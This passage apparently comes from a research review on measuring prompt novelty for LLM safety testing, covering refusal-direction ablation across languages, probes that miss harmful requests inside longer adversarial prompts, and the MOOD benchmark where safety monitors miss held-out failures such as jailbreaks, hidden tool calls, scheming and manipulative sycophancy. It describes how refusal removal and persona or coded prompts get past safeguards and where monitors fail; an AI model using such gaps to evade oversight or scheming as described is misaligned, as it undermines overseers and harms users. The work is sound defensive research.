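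*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extends an earlier study to Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. The earlier study found that refusal directions work almost perfectly across languages in which the model reliably refuses, but Yoruba was its only language with really scarce resources. Ivanova repeated its method on Qwen2.5-14B and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. The last column gives the results for English requests after removing a direction computed from prompts in each language.

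| Language | Compliance, no intervention | After removing the English direction | After adding the English direction | Compliance in English after removing this language's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 99.8% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 93.2% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 5.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 33.2% |

The English direction has some effect in every language tested, though adding it restores refusals almost completely in Belarusian but only partly in Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction works nearly as well on English as the English direction does. The Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English, and Ivanova found that it doesn't increase compliance in Bashkir either. How well a direction transfers seems to depend on how reliably the model refuses in the language the direction came from. A tester should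 compute the direction from prompts in a language where the model does refuse, because otherwise the projection may be mostly noise.

Ivanova also found that harmful and harmless prompts are poorly separated in the rarer languages, which seems to contradict the high AUROCs. She measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. A score of 1 means clean separation and 0 means complete overlap. The scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir.

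But a silhouette score can be near zero even when an AUROC is near 1, because it is computed from distances, which include variation in every direction. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the means of the two groups differ by 4 units along a single direction. The AUROC along that direction is about 0.998. Two prompts from the same group are on average about 90.5 units apart, and two from different groups about 90.6, so the silhouette score is about 0.001. So her results and those of Aziz and colleagues may both be right. The two sets of results also come from different languages and models of different sizes.

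Ivanova took her readings at layer 30, which the method had selected for English. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was nearly orthogonal to the English one (a cosine of about −0.01). The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25, so a weak reading at layer 30 might partly reflect a signal that appears at a different layer. She tested only one model, and she checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so her confidence is lowest for Bashkir.

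### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model can recognize a prompt as harmful without refusing it, which makes a weak refusal reading harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness dominates at the last token of the user's message and the tendency to refuse dominates at the end of the template. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took a direction from each position, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and compared the two directions layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B. They were most alike at around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. A reading in a late layer can therefore separate the two signals, which are mixed in the middle layers.

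They then measured both signals at layer 27 for three kinds of adversarial prompts, using only prompts that had gotten a harmful answer.

| Kind of prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary harmful request | Strong | Strong |
| Request framed around a persona | Strong | Weak |
| Reworded request | Weak | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Weak | Weak |
| Benign request | Weak | Weak |

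Qwen2.5-7B showed similar patterns. The model answered the reworded requests even though they had a strong refusal signal, which doesn't fit Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. A strong signal before the reply evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal, at least at that layer.

The persona prompts are a different kind of counterexample to the novelty argument. Persona framing is one of the best-known ways of getting around safety training, so developers could easily have included such prompts in their training data. If they did, these prompts combine a familiar format with a weak refusal signal. The requests disguised as code may well be novel, but both signals are about the same for them as for benign requests, such as a question about stew.

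Chua and colleagues also measured signals during the reply by averaging the hidden states of its first 32 tokens. Replies to persona prompts and reworded requests resembled ordinary harmful text on both signals, while replies to code requests fell in a separate region with weaker signals. So the model's hidden states can reflect harm in the text it is writing even when they did not reflect harm in the prompt, and a measurement taken before the reply would miss this.

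A tester who reads both signals at least learns more about the failure. A strong harmfulness signal with a weak refusal signal suggests that the model detected the harm but that this didn't lead to refusal. If both signals are weak, the prompt could be harmless, impossible for the model to decode, or harmful in a form that hides the harm.

### Refusals of different kinds

The single refusal direction discussed so far was computed from dangerous or illegal requests. Models also refuse for other reasons, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to right angles. The directions for safety categories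 were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

A cosine of 0.5 means that half of any movement along one direction appears as movement along the other. If an incomplete question moves the hidden state 5 units along the direction for incomplete questions, the projection onto the safety direction rises by only 2.5 units. It doesn't rise at all if the two directions are at right angles. The model could therefore refuse the question firmly while this projection stayed low.

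When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals nearly disappeared, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. A single direction can therefore control refusal well, even though it does not measure every kind of refusal well.

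There is also evidence that refusal involves several directions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, cites work by Wollschläger and others that found cones of directions, any of which could control refusal. If so, a model's activations could project weakly onto the direction the tester chose and strongly onto another direction in the cone.

Refusals for lack of knowledge bear more directly on novelty, because they are responses to unfamiliar content. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, such as the phone number of an invented person, and another makes a similar request about a real and sensitive target. The other two are minimally edited versions that a model should answer. The dataset includes only prompts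 on which all six models tested (three chat models and a fine-tuned version of each) behaved as intended.

For each type of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. They also trained a classifier to separate the unsafe prompts from their safe versions. Applied without changes to the questions about invented things, it separated them from their answerable versions with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the questions about invented things reached only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts.

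A question about an invented person should therefore activate the safety refusal direction fairly strongly. The novelty argument predicts weak activation, since the model can't have seen the invented person in training. The form of the question may still be familiar, because developers often train models to admit ignorance. Even so, a tester who concluded from the strong activation that the prompt closely resembled the safety training data would probably be wrong.

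### What a reading at the last token misses

Most of these studies take one reading per prompt, at or near its last token. The template tokens that follow the user's message affect refusal. When Zhao and colleagues deleted them, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B.

The best token position for reading the activation varies by model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads Qwen3-8B at the last token and Llama-3.1-8B at the fifth from the end. Joad and colleagues read Gemma-2-9B at the second-to-last token, and Ivanova read Qwen2.5-14B at the fourth from the end. A tester can't simply reuse one paper's layer and position on another model.

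A bigger problem is that the evidence of harm may be elsewhere in the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state at the last token, on plain harmful and benign prompts. Doda then tested it on harmful requests from the SorryBench set, on the same requests inside longer adversarial prompts, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe. The table shows the share of prompts the probe flagged.

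| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests inside longer prompts | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts that sound unsafe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The first two rows use the same requests, so the surrounding text must have changed the last token's hidden state. A trained probe is more flexible than a projection onto the difference of means, but giving it more capacity did not reliably improve detection. With a readout 16 times as wide, detection of the longer prompts rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

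The missed prompts differed greatly from benign ones, but almost entirely in directions the probe doesn't use, as in the two-coordinate example. Doda computed the vector from the mean hidden state of the benign training prompts to that of the missed prompts. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length, depending on the model, lay within the part of the hidden state that the probe uses.

Across the three models, the probe missed 696 of the longer prompts. In 279 of these, Doda could locate the original request, and the same probe flagged it there every time. The probe could detect the harmful request at its own position, but the last token no longer carried the signal.

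Running the probe on every token and keeping the highest score flagged all of the adversarial prompts, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 on XSTest (on a scale from 0 to 1), while the last-token score averaged 0.229. A prompt can score high at an alarming word even if the rest of the sentence makes clear that the request is harmless. Taking the highest projection over all tokens might well cause similar false alarms.

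Doda got better results from the whole sequence of hidden states. He fitted one statistical model to the sequences from harmful prompts and another to those from benign prompts, then scored each new prompt by the difference between the two log-likelihoods, divided by the prompt's length. This flagged 97.0% to 98.1% of the longer adversarial prompts and 6.0% to 15.0% of the XSTest prompts. He presents the score as a diagnostic, not a finished detector. Because it contrasts harmful with benign prompts, it measures apparent harm rather than novelty, as the contrastive Mahalanobis score does. A tester who wants to measure novelty can instead feed the refusal-direction readings from all the layers to an outlier detector fitted on ordinary prompts.

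## A controlled test on alignment failures kept out of training

To test whether a novelty score detects novel safety failures, a researcher has to know which failures are novel to the model. This is nearly impossible for an off-the-shelf chat model, because its developer has trained it on vast safety datasets that outsiders can't inspect. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own models on a restricted dataset, then tested them on kinds of failure that the dataset leaves out. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is the source of the Swahili false alarms described at the start.

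The trained models are monitors, which read a finished conversation and score it. A safety tester usually wants to know how new a prompt is to the model that will answer it, so the results apply only partly to that question.

### The training set and the seven failures

The training set has 85,164 conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. Each of the seven test sets contains a kind of unsafe conversation that the training set was meant to exclude. Some of these conversations involve tools, which are programs an assistant can call, for example to send an email.

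To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues wrote rules describing what makes each test set unusual, then had a judge model apply the rules to samples from the training and test sets.

| Test set | What the rules look for | Matches in training sample | Matches in test sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | An encoded request, a harmful question padded with irrelevant text, or a make-believe setting | 2.9% | 98.0% |
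| Missing tools | The assistant misuses tools or makes up their results | 1.4% | 99.2% |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant makes an unrelated tool call and doesn't disclose it | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security holes | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful hidden goal | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user far beyond ordinary encouragement | 0.3% | 100.0% |
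| Controlling | The assistant subtly steers users into harming themselves | 7.8% | 92.8% |

They attribute most of the matches in the training sample to mistakes by the judge. That may be right, but the 7.8% for the controlling set is high enough to matter. The monitors also did best on that set, so some of their success may come from failures that were not really new to them. In a separate check, the test conversations overlapped with the training ones in length and reading difficulty, so a monitor can't separate them by those features alone.

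Only the jailbreak rules rest entirely on the user's message. One of the jailbreak conversations contains a request in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, similar to the coded request among the running examples. In the scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets, the prompts are ordinary and the replies are unusual. For example, one user asks how to return an item without a receipt, and the assistant advises lying to the shop and making a scene. A measure of prompt novelty should not flag such a conversation, and a tester looking for novel prompts would not want it flagged.

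The prompts in the other three sets include programming tasks or lists of available tools, which are probably rare in the training conversations, but the failure is still in the assistant's actions. In one case, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails out the user's data before answering.

### How the monitors compute their scores

Feng and colleagues first built a guard model by attaching a small classifier to a pretrained model and fine-tuning the result on the training set to predict whether a conversation is safe or unsafe. The guard classifies the prompt and the reply together, since an unsafe prompt can still get a safe reply.

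For the perplexity detector, they fine-tuned another copy of the pretrained model to predict every token of the safe training conversations, including the user's messages. They score a new conversation by its average perplexity per token under this copy. Unlike a commercial chat model, whose developer may have masked the user's tokens, this copy has learned to predict prompts like those in the reference set. But its perplexity still reflects how ordinary the text is, because they did not subtract the base model's log-likelihood.

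The Mahalanobis detector takes the trained guard model's final-layer hidden state at the last token of each safe training conversation and fits a Gaussian to these vectors. A new conversation's score is its distance from that Gaussian.

They then added each detector's score to the guard's:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

The weight λ is needed because the two scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard's raw outputs were much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. To use both detectors at once, they put the two detector scores on a common scale and averaged them. No conversation from the seven held-out sets influenced the weight. This matters for a fair test because a detector should not be tuned on the failures it is supposed to discover.

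Finally, they set each method's threshold to flag 1% of the safe in-distribution test conversations and measured recall on each unsafe set.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose λ is 0.1, the threshold for the combined score is 2, and the threshold for the guard alone is −1.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged by the guard alone | Flagged by the combination |
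| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safe chat | −6 | 60 | 0 | No | No |
| Coded request, answered | −2 | 85 | 6.5 | No | Yes |
| Insecure code | −6 | 65 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Stew question in Swahili, answered | −7 | 100 | 3 | No | Yes |

Using the distance catches the coded request that the guard narrowly missed, but it also overrides the guard's correct and confident judgment of the stew question. The rule for choosing λ doesn't prevent this because it uses only familiar conversations, where a heavy weight on novelty does little harm.

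### Results for Gemma 2 9B

The table gives recall at 1% false positives for monitors built from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The last row is computed from the rows above it.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe, familiar kind | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
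| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average, as published | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published average includes unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, which every version of the monitor handles well. Leaving them out lowers all four averages by 6 to 8 percentage points, but the methods rank in the same order and adding both detectors helps slightly more.

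Jailbreaks account for more than two-fifths of that gain. This is encouraging for testing novel prompts, since jailbreaks are the only set in which the prompt is the unusual part. But each jailbreak conversation also contains the harmful reply, and Feng and colleagues did not score the prompts separately, so these results don't show how much of the rise from 46.3% to 70.0% the prompts alone would have produced.

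The detectors barely helped with insecure code and missing tools. A monitor that assigned scores at random would flag about 1% of any set at this threshold, so flag rates of 0.6% and 0.7% are no better than guessing. The guard flagged 0.0% of the insecure code conversations, so it rated all of them safer than the riskiest 1% of ordinary safe chats.

Feng and colleagues report results for the detectors almost entirely in combination with the guard, so the table doesn't show how well perplexity or Mahalanobis distance does alone. A detector that catches half of the jailbreaks would add nothing if the guard already caught the same half. The combination can also catch a conversation that neither score would flag alone.

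The test also included two approaches that don't use likelihoods or distances. An ensemble of five guards, which takes the highest of the five scores, averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard, because the five gave nearly the same scores. General instruction-tuned models, prompted to rate how well a conversation fitted a set of written principles, averaged 18.2%. These models gave a few ordinary safe conversations very bad ratings, which forced the threshold to an extreme value. As a result, recall was zero on every set for five of the six base models tried.

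### How stable the ranking is

An appendix repeats the comparison at three false positive rates. At the 1% rate, it gives 43.1% for the guard with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 44.8% in the main results, and 44.8% for the guard with both detectors, compared with 45.7%. The mismatch may come from a copying error, but it is as large as some of the differences between methods, so the ranking of the three combinations is uncertain.

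The ranking also depends on the threshold. In the appendix, adding Mahalanobis distance raises average recall from 33.7% to 34.9% at a 0.5% false positive rate, but from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. Adding perplexity instead helps more at 0.5%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance alone works better than adding both detectors, which gives 50.2%.

Results for other models are more reassuring about the general effect. Every combination beat the guard alone for all six base models, although sometimes by a fraction of a point. These are the published averages:

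| Base model | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.6% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 32.1% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 35.4% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 41.4% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

Feng and colleagues point out that the smallest Qwen monitor with both detectors matches a guard about 20 times its size without either detector (36.7% against 36.0%). This does not hold for Gemma, where the 2B monitor with both detectors is well behind the 27B guard. Feng and colleagues suggest that the 27B model may have needed different training settings.

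### Where each detector helps

Perplexity helps when many tokens in a conversation are unusual. A sycophantic reply has flattering words throughout, which raise the average. When an assistant calls the wrong tool, only a few tokens are odd, and averaging dilutes their effect. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pizza and an assistant that calls a mortgage calculator, where the conversation is absurd but hardly any single token is surprising.

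To study the Mahalanobis detector, they plotted the Qwen2.5 32B guard's representations of 200 conversations from each test set. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. The sycophancy and controlling sets lay along the same line, and the detector improved recall on them only modestly. The insecure code set and the two tool sets lay furthest from the line and had the largest relative improvement.

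That explanation is weaker in absolute terms. Recall on insecure code in the same model rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative improvement that still leaves nearly every case undetected. The largest absolute gains were on jailbreaks (from 32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (from 24.8% to 43.4%). Although insecure-code conversations were visibly off the line, most evidently weren't unusual enough to pass the threshold that only 1% of safe conversations exceed.

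Several test sets look familiar in the plot although they count as unfamiliar under the rules. Feng and colleagues argue that a model's hidden states can drop distinctions that didn't matter for its training task. Learning to separate safe from unsafe chats didn't require a guard to represent flattery as such. If its hidden states dropped that distinction, a small distance is poor evidence that a conversation resembles the reference set, because it could equally mean that the model places different things in the same region.

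Detectors also performed unevenly outside MOOD. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested Mahalanobis distance from a trusted set of examples at each layer, along with many other scores computed from a model's internal features. Some detectors separated anomalous from ordinary data very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

### Which checkpoint supplies the activations

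Feng and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance in both the pretrained Gemma 2 9B and the guard they fine-tuned from it. In each model, they reduced each conversation to one vector in three ways: the average over all tokens, the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, and the last token's vector. The entries are average recall for the guard combined with the detector. The guard alone had an average recall of 38.8%.

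| Model that supplies the activations | Average | Largest value | Last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuned guard | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Five of the six versions of Mahalanobis distance add less than 2 points to the guard. The benefit in this benchmark depends almost entirely on using the guard's last token. On jailbreaks, that version reached 64.7%, compared with 50.0% for the version using the pretrained model's last token.

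They offer two reasons. The guard's classifier reads the last token, so training shaped that token's vector to separate safe from unsafe conversations. Attention also runs only backwards in these models, so only the last token can collect information from the whole conversation. The second reason also applies to the pretrained model, yet the last token did no better than the average there, so the first reason probably explains most of the difference.

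But if the first reason is right, the distance measures more than novelty. The reference set contains only safe conversations, so a conversation can be far from it because it resembles the unsafe training conversations, which are not novel. The guard's training would have increased that separation. This is useful for catching harmful conversations, but for a tester who wants to know whether a prompt is new, the distance mixes novelty with the model's judgment of harm.

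*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) avoids this mixture. It also measures Mahalanobis distance inside a guard model, but it computes one mean for the safe training prompts and another for the unsafe ones, and scores a new input by the smaller of the two distances, so an ordinary harmful request gets a low score. But AdaptiveGuard averages the token vectors of the second-to-last layer, and averaging did poorly in Feng and colleagues' comparison. They did not test that layer or a reference set with two means, so it is unclear how far their result applies to AdaptiveGuard.

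A threshold that works on one checkpoint can also fail on another. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear classifiers on a model's hidden states and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then updated the model without changing the classifiers or thresholds. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in their main comparisons. An update that raises every score equally preserves the ranking but pushes many benign prompts over the threshold.

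A Mahalanobis detector differs from their classifiers, but it seems open to the same problem if its mean, covariance matrix and threshold are taken from one checkpoint and used on another. A tester who compares two versions of a model should recompute all three for each version.

### Adding other failures to the training set

Feng and colleagues also used MOOD to test how training on one kind of failure affects recall on others. They added one held-out set at a time to the training data of the Gemma 2 9B guard and measured its recall on the other sets, without using a novelty detector. Adding hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, and adding missing tools raised recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 12.3%. The two sets are less novel relative to each other than to the original training data.

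They then tested whether variety in the training data helps beyond such resemblances. For each test set, they trained one guard on the original data plus all six other sets, and compared it with the combined catches of six guards that each had one of those sets in their training data. The single guard caught more scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and more hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), but fewer jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%). Insecure code remained almost undetected at 1.9%. They conclude that more varied training data helps detect some new failures, but not reliably.

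The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety, because each of the six guards may flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard flags 1%. Even so, a guard trained on six other kinds of failure missed 98% of the insecure code, so a developer can't rely on varied safety data to cover every new kind of failure.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

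The seven held-out sets contain only unsafe conversations, so a high novelty score on them always counts as a success. To test the detectors on new but harmless text, Feng and colleagues kept the same thresholds and translated safe conversations into Swahili, including a knock-knock joke about a banana and an orange.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall, as published | Harmless Swahili flagged |
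| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili samples added to the reference set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The guard alone flagged none of them, so the detectors caused all the false alarms. The Mahalanobis combination would almost certainly flag the stew question with its answer. That flag would be correct as a measurement of distance from the reference set, which contained essentially no Swahili, but useless as a sign that something has gone wrong.

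Perplexity caused far fewer false alarms, plausibly because Gemma had learned some Swahili in pretraining and fine-tuning on safe English chats didn't remove it. The perplexity detector would then still partly measure distance from the pretraining text, where Swahili is less unusual. The guard's last token comes from a model whose fine-tuning included almost no Swahili conversations, safe or unsafe. The two combinations also use different weights, which could explain some of the gap.

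The 20 added samples removed most of the false alarms without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. But the remaining false alarm rate of 7.6% is still several times the intended 1%, and someone has to notice each new kind of harmless conversation before adding samples of it. A service with users in a hundred languages would need samples of each, and perhaps of each unusual format as well.

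The repair could also make the monitor worse in a way that MOOD can't measure. Once Swahili is part of the safe reference set, a harmful Swahili conversation is closer to that set too, so catching it depends more on the guard. The guard flagged 0.0% of harmless Swahili, which might mean that it can tell harmful Swahili from harmless Swahili, or that it rates almost anything in Swahili as safe. None of the seven held-out sets consists of harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the repaired monitor would still flag the Swahili request.

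## Distances computed by an external embedding model

A tester who can't get the evaluated model's token probabilities or hidden states can still use a separate model to turn the prompts into vectors and measure the distances between those vectors.

### From text to a score

Researchers usually call the separate model an encoder. It is typically a small language model trained on pairs of related texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two popular open encoders are all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each text into 384 numbers, and all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768. Both scale every vector to length one, so the cosine similarity of two texts is the dot product of their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

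To score a prompt x, the tester embeds it and every reference prompt r, finds the reference prompt with the highest cosine similarity, and subtracts that similarity from 1:

novelty(x) = 1 − max over r of cos(e(x), e(r))

Here e(x) is the encoder's vector for x. Suppose vectors have only two coordinates and the reference set contains two requests, one for help with shoplifting, with vector (0.8, 0.6), and one for a phishing email, with vector (0, 1).

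| New prompt | Vector | Cosine with shoplifting | Cosine with phishing | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request (vandalism) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Question about bean stew, in English | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.00 | −0.80 | 1.00 |

The plain request gets a low score because it resembles the shoplifting request, and its low similarity to the phishing request doesn't matter.

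Some testers instead compare a prompt with the average of the reference vectors, which can reverse the ranking. In this example the average points along (0.45, 0.89). An exact copy of the shoplifting request has a cosine of 0.89 with the average, so its novelty is 0.11. A prompt that points along the average has a novelty of 0, even though it matches neither reference prompt. The nearest-prompt score gives the copy 0 and the other prompt 0.11. A single Gaussian has the same weakness when the reference prompts form several clusters.

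Adding reference prompts can only lower the nearest-prompt score, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same reference set. One strange reference prompt also makes every prompt near it look familiar. Averaging over several neighbours reduces that effect. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu et al., 2026) averages the cosine over the 16 nearest texts, but to measure how varied a model's harmful outputs are, not how novel a prompt is.

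### One number for every model

The score depends only on the encoder, the reference set and the prompt, so a tester can publish one number per prompt and use it for every model, including closed ones. The number also stays the same when a developer retrains a model, whereas refusal projections for the same prompt can change between versions.

A score that doesn't depend on the model being tested helps most when several models share their training data but respond differently to the same prompts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained versions of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with four methods that learn from preferences between replies. All four used the same mixture of general instructions and safety data. On 1,000 harmful prompts from a different source, the four models gave harmful answers to 0.4%, 2.6%, 37.1% and 50.1%.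 An external distance from the safety data to these prompts would be identical for all four models, so the spread must come from the training methods rather than the novelty of the prompts.

Comparing models from different developers is harder. The distance from a public set of English safety prompts to the Swahili request is the same for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, so it can't help explain why Gemma refuses more often. A tester could use an encoder to measure the distance from each developer's own safety data, but only with access to that data.

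### Differences that cosine similarity mostly misses

An encoder's vectors mainly reflect subject matter, which is useful for detecting requests for new kinds of harm. If such a request is plainly worded, it has ordinary perplexity, but its vector should be some distance from those of reference prompts about other harms.

Subject matter doesn't determine whether a model should refuse, though. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows that plain cosine similarity captures little of the difference between safe and unsafe text, using responses rather than prompts. The test used 1,743 pairs from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. One score was a response's cosine similarity to the average of known-safe responses, a rule that other researchers had proposed in 2025 for detecting hidden misbehaviour. The other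 was its projection onto the difference between the safe and unsafe averages. The table gives each score's AUROC for ranking safe responses above unsafe ones.

| Encoder | Cosine between safe and unsafe averages | Similarity to safe average | Difference of averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.967 | 0.491 | 0.668 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.964 | 0.457 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged hidden states | 0.998 | 0.501 | 0.716 |
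| Qwen2.5-3B, averaged hidden states | 0.999 | 0.481 | 0.738 |

The safe and unsafe averages point in almost the same direction because both kinds of response are about the same subjects. Similarity to the safe average was no better than chance, and response length alone did better, at 0.595. The last column shows that the vectors contain information about safety, but the shared subject outweighs it in a plain cosine similarity. The same is probably true of prompts. A Mahalanobis detector whose reference data covered sending text messages misjudged the request to read a friend's messages, and an encoder probably would too.

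Similarity to one set also doesn't show in which direction a text differs from it. Kadadekar proves this with a simple construction. Suppose the average safe vector has length 0.5 along some direction. If the unsafe responses average 0.3 along that direction, they score lower than the safe ones, and if they average 0.8, they score higher. The safe data is the same in both cases, so more of it wouldn't show which case holds. A prompt far from the safety set could therefore be a question about stew or a dangerous request.

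Encoders also truncate long texts. In their standard configuration, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 processes at most 256 tokens and all-mpnet-base-v2 at most 384. If a user puts the coded request after a few pages of ordinary English, the evaluated model processes the whole prompt, but the encoder cuts off the request, so the request has no effect on the score.

Short, unusual strings within the limit may not change the vector much either, because encoders are trained to give similar vectors to different wordings of the same thing. A harmful request followed by a string of junk could stay close to the reference prompts even if the string makes the evaluated model comply. The encoder could also place a request about vandalism far from one about tax fraud when the evaluated model refuses both in much the same way, and a tester would then overstate how much the model had generalized.

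The evaluated model's own vectors are more likely than an external encoder's to reflect what it reacts to. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, extracted refusal triggers from the harmful prompts in a model's training data. Harmless queries that the model refused were closer to these triggers in its hidden states than harmless queries it answered. An external encoder played no part in those refusals, so its distances may not correlate with them.

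Adding a measure of shared words fixes some of this. Ma and colleagues used one to stop a model from repeating itself while it generated their dataset. They compared each new text with all the earlier ones using a weighted sum of cosine similarity and BM25, a word-overlap score from search engines, and kept the highest value. The coded request shares almost no words with English safety prompts, so its overlap would be near zero wherever the encoder placed it.

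### A harder test set that looked familiar

Janiak and colleagues also used the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare four sets of general instructions with the data on which they had first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. They expected one set, Sequential Instructions, to be out-of-distribution because its creators had turned ordinary prompts into harder, multi-step ones. However, it was more similar to the training data than the in-distribution test set was.

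The table's last column gives the change in factuality relative to the in-distribution set, in percentage points, across six training or sampling methods. Factuality here is the share of answers that a judge model rated at least as good as a reference answer.

| Test set | Prompts | Similarity to fine-tuning data | Change in factuality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution instructions | 1,033 | 0.1338 | – |
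| AlpacaEval | 805 | 0.0793 | −17.3 to −12.5 |
| Sequential Instructions | 533 | 0.1503 | −3.1 to +5.6 |
| Reddit posts to summarize | 1,311 | 0.0233 | Not comparable (different scoring) |

The measure is partly responsible. Janiak and colleagues describe the numbers as cosine similarities of average embeddings. But two samples of a thousand or more prompts of the same kind should have nearly identical average embeddings, so the cosine for the in-distribution set should be close to 1, not 0.13. The numbers look more like the average cosine over all pairs of a test prompt and a training prompt. Either way, the measure hardly responds to close matches, unlike a nearest-prompt score. If a test prompt were an exact copy of one of roughly 10,000 training prompts, its average cosine with them would rise by less than 0.0001.

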